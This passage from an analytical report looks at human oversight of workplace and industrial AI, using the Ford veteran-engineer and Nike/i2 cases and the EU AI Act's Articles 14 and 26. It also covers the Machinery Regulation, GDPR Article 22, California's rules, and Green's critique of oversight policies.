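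Over three years, Ford took on 350 veterans, whom it calls "gray beards". According to Fortune (2026), they train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working. They also run mandatory troubleshooting meetings and look for likely faults early in development.

According to Ford's account in Transport Topics, many of the 350 engineers were former employees and others came from suppliers. The Next Web (2026) adds that Ford promoted some of them from within, and that Poon was vague about why the earlier engineers had left. Several headlines instead described engineers who lost their jobs to AI and then got them back. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026), for example, says that Ford hired a reported 300 engineers after laying them off for AI.

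Ford did cut jobs in those years. IBTimes UK counts about 5,300 salaried positions cut since a peak in 2020, while Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) gives a higher figure. Neither figure shows how many of those jobs were lost because of software. Some engineers may have retired, moved to a competitor or lost their jobs in ordinary cost-cutting.

The evidence that the veterans helped is a ranking. JD Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026) announced the results of its yearly American study, which counts the problems owners have in their first 90 days with a new vehicle. Ford came first among mass-market brands, for the first time in 16 years. IBTimes UK gives its score as 152 problems per 100 vehicles, down from 193 a year earlier. But the whole industry improved from 192 to 175 in the same year, so Ford's gain beyond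 the general trend was

(193 − 152) − (192 − 175) = 41 − 17 = 24 problems per 100 vehicles

That is still a large improvement, and it includes the effect of everything Ford did differently from its competitors. Ford's remedy for disappointing automation also included a software quality team of 40 people and more than 100,000 new automated tests. According to an announcement on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country, the tests simulate unpredictable everyday use, and code has to pass them before it reaches a vehicle. Ford also involved suppliers earlier in development, and says that this cut problems at launch by about 30 per cent in the first year.

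The timing is ambiguous too. By the summer of 2025 Ford had been hiring veterans for about two years, yet its score was still slightly worse than the industry average. Their work may have taken that long to reach the cars on sale, because engineers settle much of a car's design well before anyone buys it. Or something else may have changed in the last year. Ford could check by comparing parts that the veterans reviewed with parts that they didn't, but it probably sent them first to the most troublesome parts, which had the most room to improve.

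Ford's recall figures are less encouraging so far. The company issued a record 153 recall campaigns in 2025 and another 51 in the first half of 2026. Its executives say that recalls mostly concern older vehicles and should fall later. That is reasonable, but it means the best measure of lasting quality isn't available yet.

The case also bears only partly on prescriptive analytics. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reports that Ford's 900 AI cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. A camera makes a quality-release decision if it stops a car from leaving the plant, but not if it only marks a scratch for somebody else to judge. A tool that checks a design against requirements diagnoses faults but doesn't prescribe the new design. The case does illustrate how software can perform worse as the people around it leave, even if nobody changes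 it. The veterans who reprogram the tools are turning their private information into data, so Ford may need them less for known problems such as the plug by the exhaust, but presumably will need them just as much for next year's new parts.

### Nike, i2 and the question of blame

Ford's executives blamed their own company, but when a company and its software supplier are both involved, each tends to blame the other. In February 2001 Nike warned that its quarterly sales would fall up to 100 million dollars short of expectations. It pointed to problems with its new demand and supply planning system, which used software from i2 Technologies and had left Nike with too many of some shoes and too few of others. i2 replied that Nike had customised the software heavily and had not followed i2's advice on introducing it.

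Both accounts could be true. Customising can introduce faults into software that works well elsewhere, and a company may customise it because the standard version doesn't suit the business. Separating the causes would have required running Nike's original data through both the standard and the customised program and comparing the orders. Neither company was well placed to do this impartially, since Nike had to reassure its investors and i2 had to reassure its other customers.

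Long delays also make such errors hard to catch. Shoe factories need their orders months before the season starts. A supermarket manager who gets 4,000 cartons instead of 400 notices the next morning, but a planner who orders too many pairs of a basketball shoe in spring may see no sign of the error until autumn. To catch it sooner, she would need a simple check when ordering, such as a comparison with last year's quantity, and the authority to hold the order while somebody investigates.

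### What surveys ask, and whom

A survey asking many manufacturers how far they let software act without approval could in principle estimate how common each arrangement is, which single cases can't do. The answers would depend heavily on how the question was worded. If asked whether AI "makes decisions" in the supply chain, a company whose orders go out unless a planner stops them might answer yes, and so might a company whose planners approve every order but hardly ever read them. A third company might answer no because its managers are formally in charge, even though they have no time to change anything.

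A company asked how much of its ordering is automated could truthfully give a share of decisions or a share of spending, and the two can differ widely. Suppose software places 5,000 orders a day worth 20 euros each, while buyers decide on 50 worth 6,000 euros each. The company has automated 99 per cent of its ordering decisions but only 25 per cent of its spending.

Many surveys of AI at work don't cover who has authority over decisions. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* cites, alongside the Amazon story, a 2026 survey by the AI consulting firm Section in which 40 per cent of employees "in the trenches" said AI saved them no time. Time saved doesn't show whether an employee has the final say, since she can have it while saving no time, or save a great deal because her approval is no longer needed. Section sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in finding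 that companies need help with it.

Who answers a survey matters just as much. Asked about the same pilot, Amazon's spokesperson would presumably say that managers make the final decisions. A member of the team that wrote the planning documents might say that managers do so for now, and the manager who wanted enforcement switched off might say that she had to ask permission. Surveys sent only to senior executives would miss the manager's answer and perhaps the team member's.

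Executives' reasons for keeping people in charge should be read with similar care. Amazon says its algorithms still need time, testing and adjustment, a reason that will no longer apply once the software is good enough. Poon says AI is only as good as the information a company trains it on, which will remain a reason for as long as experienced people know things that nobody has recorded. Both explanations may be sincere, but they also suited the occasion. Amazon was responding to a report that its software overruled managers, and Ford was celebrating a quality award and thanking 350 engineers.

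A more useful questionnaire would cover one decision at a time and ask the people who make it the same questions. It could ask a planner to say who was able to stop yesterday's replenishment order, how many minutes that person had to do it, and when somebody last stopped one.

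## What the law requires of human oversight

For some decisions, European law requires a company to appoint a person who can override or stop its software. The duty comes mainly from the AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of certain regulated products, or one of some of those products itself, if an outside body has to assess the product. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as managing workers.

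| Decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| How many cartons to order | No | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| Which job a machine runs next | Usually no | The same duty |
| Which worker does which task | Yes, if the software uses behaviour or personal traits; no, if it uses only neutral criteria such as a permit | Data-protection law |
| When a machine must stop to protect someone | Yes, in many cases, but most of the Act's duties don't apply directly | Machinery Regulation, workplace-safety law |

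A fixed base-stock formula may not count as AI under the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Some solvers may be covered, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and lists systems based on search and optimisation among AI technologies. Even when AI is not high-risk, a company must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

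### Where staffing software and optimisers cross the line

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguishes facts about a worker's behaviour or personal traits from neutral conditions for doing the job. Software that assigns a forklift task to whoever is available and has a forklift permit is not high-risk, but software that picks the person with the best performance rating is. The Amazon manager who wanted the software to take into account who was good at "chasing" was therefore asking for a feature that would probably make it high-risk in Europe.

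Under the draft, monitoring workers is a separate ground for classifying software as high-risk, so software that automatically rates workers on deliveries per hour is high-risk even if the rating doesn't affect their pay or hours. A significant change to regular working hours counts as a decision about the terms of work, but everyday decisions don't, such as when somebody takes lunch within an assigned shift.

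Under the draft, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement, such as a manager approving the result, has no effect on a system's classification. A company can't avoid the classification by splitting the software in two either. If one program ranks workers and another uses the ranking to build the production schedule, regulators would assess them together where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The text could still change, since the Commission published it as a draft and consulted on it until 23 June 2026.

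Under the European Union's Omnibus, equipment software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control is not a safety component. But if its failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the draft's example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This software is a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

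A program that saves gas in an industrial oven is a safety component if its mistakes could cause an explosion, but not if the worst they could do is spoil a batch. If the plant has a separate shutdown system, its operator might argue that the program's failure alone endangers nobody. The amended definition doesn't clearly settle that case.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The text of the Act's oversight rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

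- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. It must build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the customer. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so someone on the loop can be enough. The article expressly covers two of the four powers described at the start of this report, altering and stopping. It doesn't give anyone on site the power to set the software's goals. If a staffing program ignores the time people spend walking between stations, a supervisor may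 be able to reverse each bad move but not correct the objective that causes it.

Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion. The Siemens workers who saw only a score rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, so training that warned them only about over-reliance could have made their results worse.

Article 26, which the Omnibus left unchanged, sets the duties of the deployer, the company that uses the system. It must:

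- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it appears to present a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace

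The word "authority" matters most for the staffing cases. If only a remote product team can switch the software off, a company would have to show that this team is competent to oversee it and responds in time. But Article 26 sets no minimum time for a decision. Even a supervisor with full formal authority has only 12 seconds for each task assignment if she is responsible for 2,400 of them in an eight-hour shift.

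### Later dates and older systems

The Omnibus postponed these obligations because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for Annex III uses, including worker management, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for safety components and regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

The rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private warehouse could therefore install a staffing program in October 2027 and keep using it without meeting Article 14 or 26. The Omnibus extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Staffing software often learns from new data, so companies and regulators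 may well disagree about whether retraining it counts as a change of design.

### Machinery and control systems

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It applies to new machines sold in the EU, with or without AI. Machines whose control systems learn must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to stop driverless vehicles and other autonomous mobile machinery or move them to a safe position.

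The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to an AI system that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the change as a sector-specific approach that excludes technical obligations. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply.

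The provisions they must reflect include the provider's duties on quality management, logs and incident reports, but not Article 26. A factory's duties as the user of such a machine will therefore come mainly from workplace-safety law. Other products, including pressure equipment, remain in Section A, so the AI Act can still apply directly to some safety components in chemical plants.

The Commission will have to decide what oversight means for a safety function. A scanner that stops a robot arm when someone steps near it must act within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve the stop in advance. Letting an operator override it easily would be dangerous. It makes more sense to let people stop the arm when the scanner hasn't than to let them restart it after the scanner has stopped it.

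Official guidance on control systems covers such questions in more detail, but it isn't binding. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partners from six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance tells operators of critical infrastructure to keep people responsible for safety, include AI failures in their safety and emergency procedures, and have a fallback that lets the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. It also advises against using large language models for safety decisions.

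The risks CISA names include bypassed safety processes and models that drift from the real process. In the earlier tank example, scale on the heater might reduce the effect of each extra kilowatt from 0.1 to 0.08 degrees. The software's plan would then leave the tank at 57.8 degrees after the cold delivery, below its limit of 58. An operator can correct the model before this happens only if somebody compares its predictions with the measured temperatures.

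### Workers' rights in Europe and in American states

European data-protection law already restricts automated decisions about workers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissing a packer would meet that threshold, but moving her to the next station for an hour probably wouldn't. The law allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by other legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

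A person who merely clicks "approve" doesn't take a decision out of Article 22. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a productivity score might count if managers nearly always follow it when deciding whom to dismiss. Very high adherence, which a software team may regard as success, could then be evidence that the decisions were automated.

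A separate EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of a delivery driver or anyone else who gets work through a digital platform. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The United States has no comparable national rule, but some states regulate parts of the same problem. Since 2022 California has required operators of large warehouses to give workers a written description of any quota that applies to them. Workers must therefore be told the rate they are expected to meet, even if they don't know how the software calculated it. Operators also may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking their breaks.

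California's privacy regulations also cover automated decisions about hiring, dismissal and the allocation of work. Businesses within their scope must comply with these provisions from January 2027. The provisions apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Software used with this level of human involvement falls outside the provisions, whereas under the European draft human involvement does not affect how software is classified. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a broader bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

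### Green's objection

Many of these rules depend on the human overseer being able to do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies, Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, because they are poor at telling an algorithm's good advice from bad. The policies can then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can introduce a faulty program, point to the official who checks its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

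Green argues that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should have to approve the plan. He was writing about government, where an algorithm may influence a prison sentence or a welfare payment. A public vote on a supermarket's ordering software would make little sense, but workers' representatives could be asked to approve staffing software. In Germany, works councils already have a say over technology that can monitor employees.

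Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness among the other requirements, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain despite them. This is a good answer if providers meet those requirements, but providers of worker-management software generally assess their own compliance, with no outside body. A flawed system could pass such an assessment and gain the respectability that worries Green.

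The field experiments offer another reply, since people are worse at some kinds of oversight than others. Buyers made better decisions than the software for new car parts, and vending workers did better when they could change only two products per machine. Stopping a system also takes less judgement than correcting it, if there is a safe fallback. Green's objection is much harder to answer when a supervisor knows only the workers' ranking and scores and has seconds to decide whether the ranking is fair.

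Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The supervisor with 12 seconds per assignment may have the power but not the information. If her bonus depends on output, she may also be reluctant to stop a program that pushes people too hard. Article 26 covers competence and authority but not bonuses.

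Companies could measure how well their overseers perform, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a difficult choice between simple checklists, which ineffective oversight may pass, and expensive tests in context. A checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button. To test whether a supervisor uses it well, the company could put 20 wrong assignments into a training copy of the system, such as giving forklift work to someone without a permit, and count how many she catches. If she catches 14, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, so one short test gives only a rough estimate. The company should also count how many correct assignments she rejects, and repeat the test after each major update, because the new version may make different mistakes.
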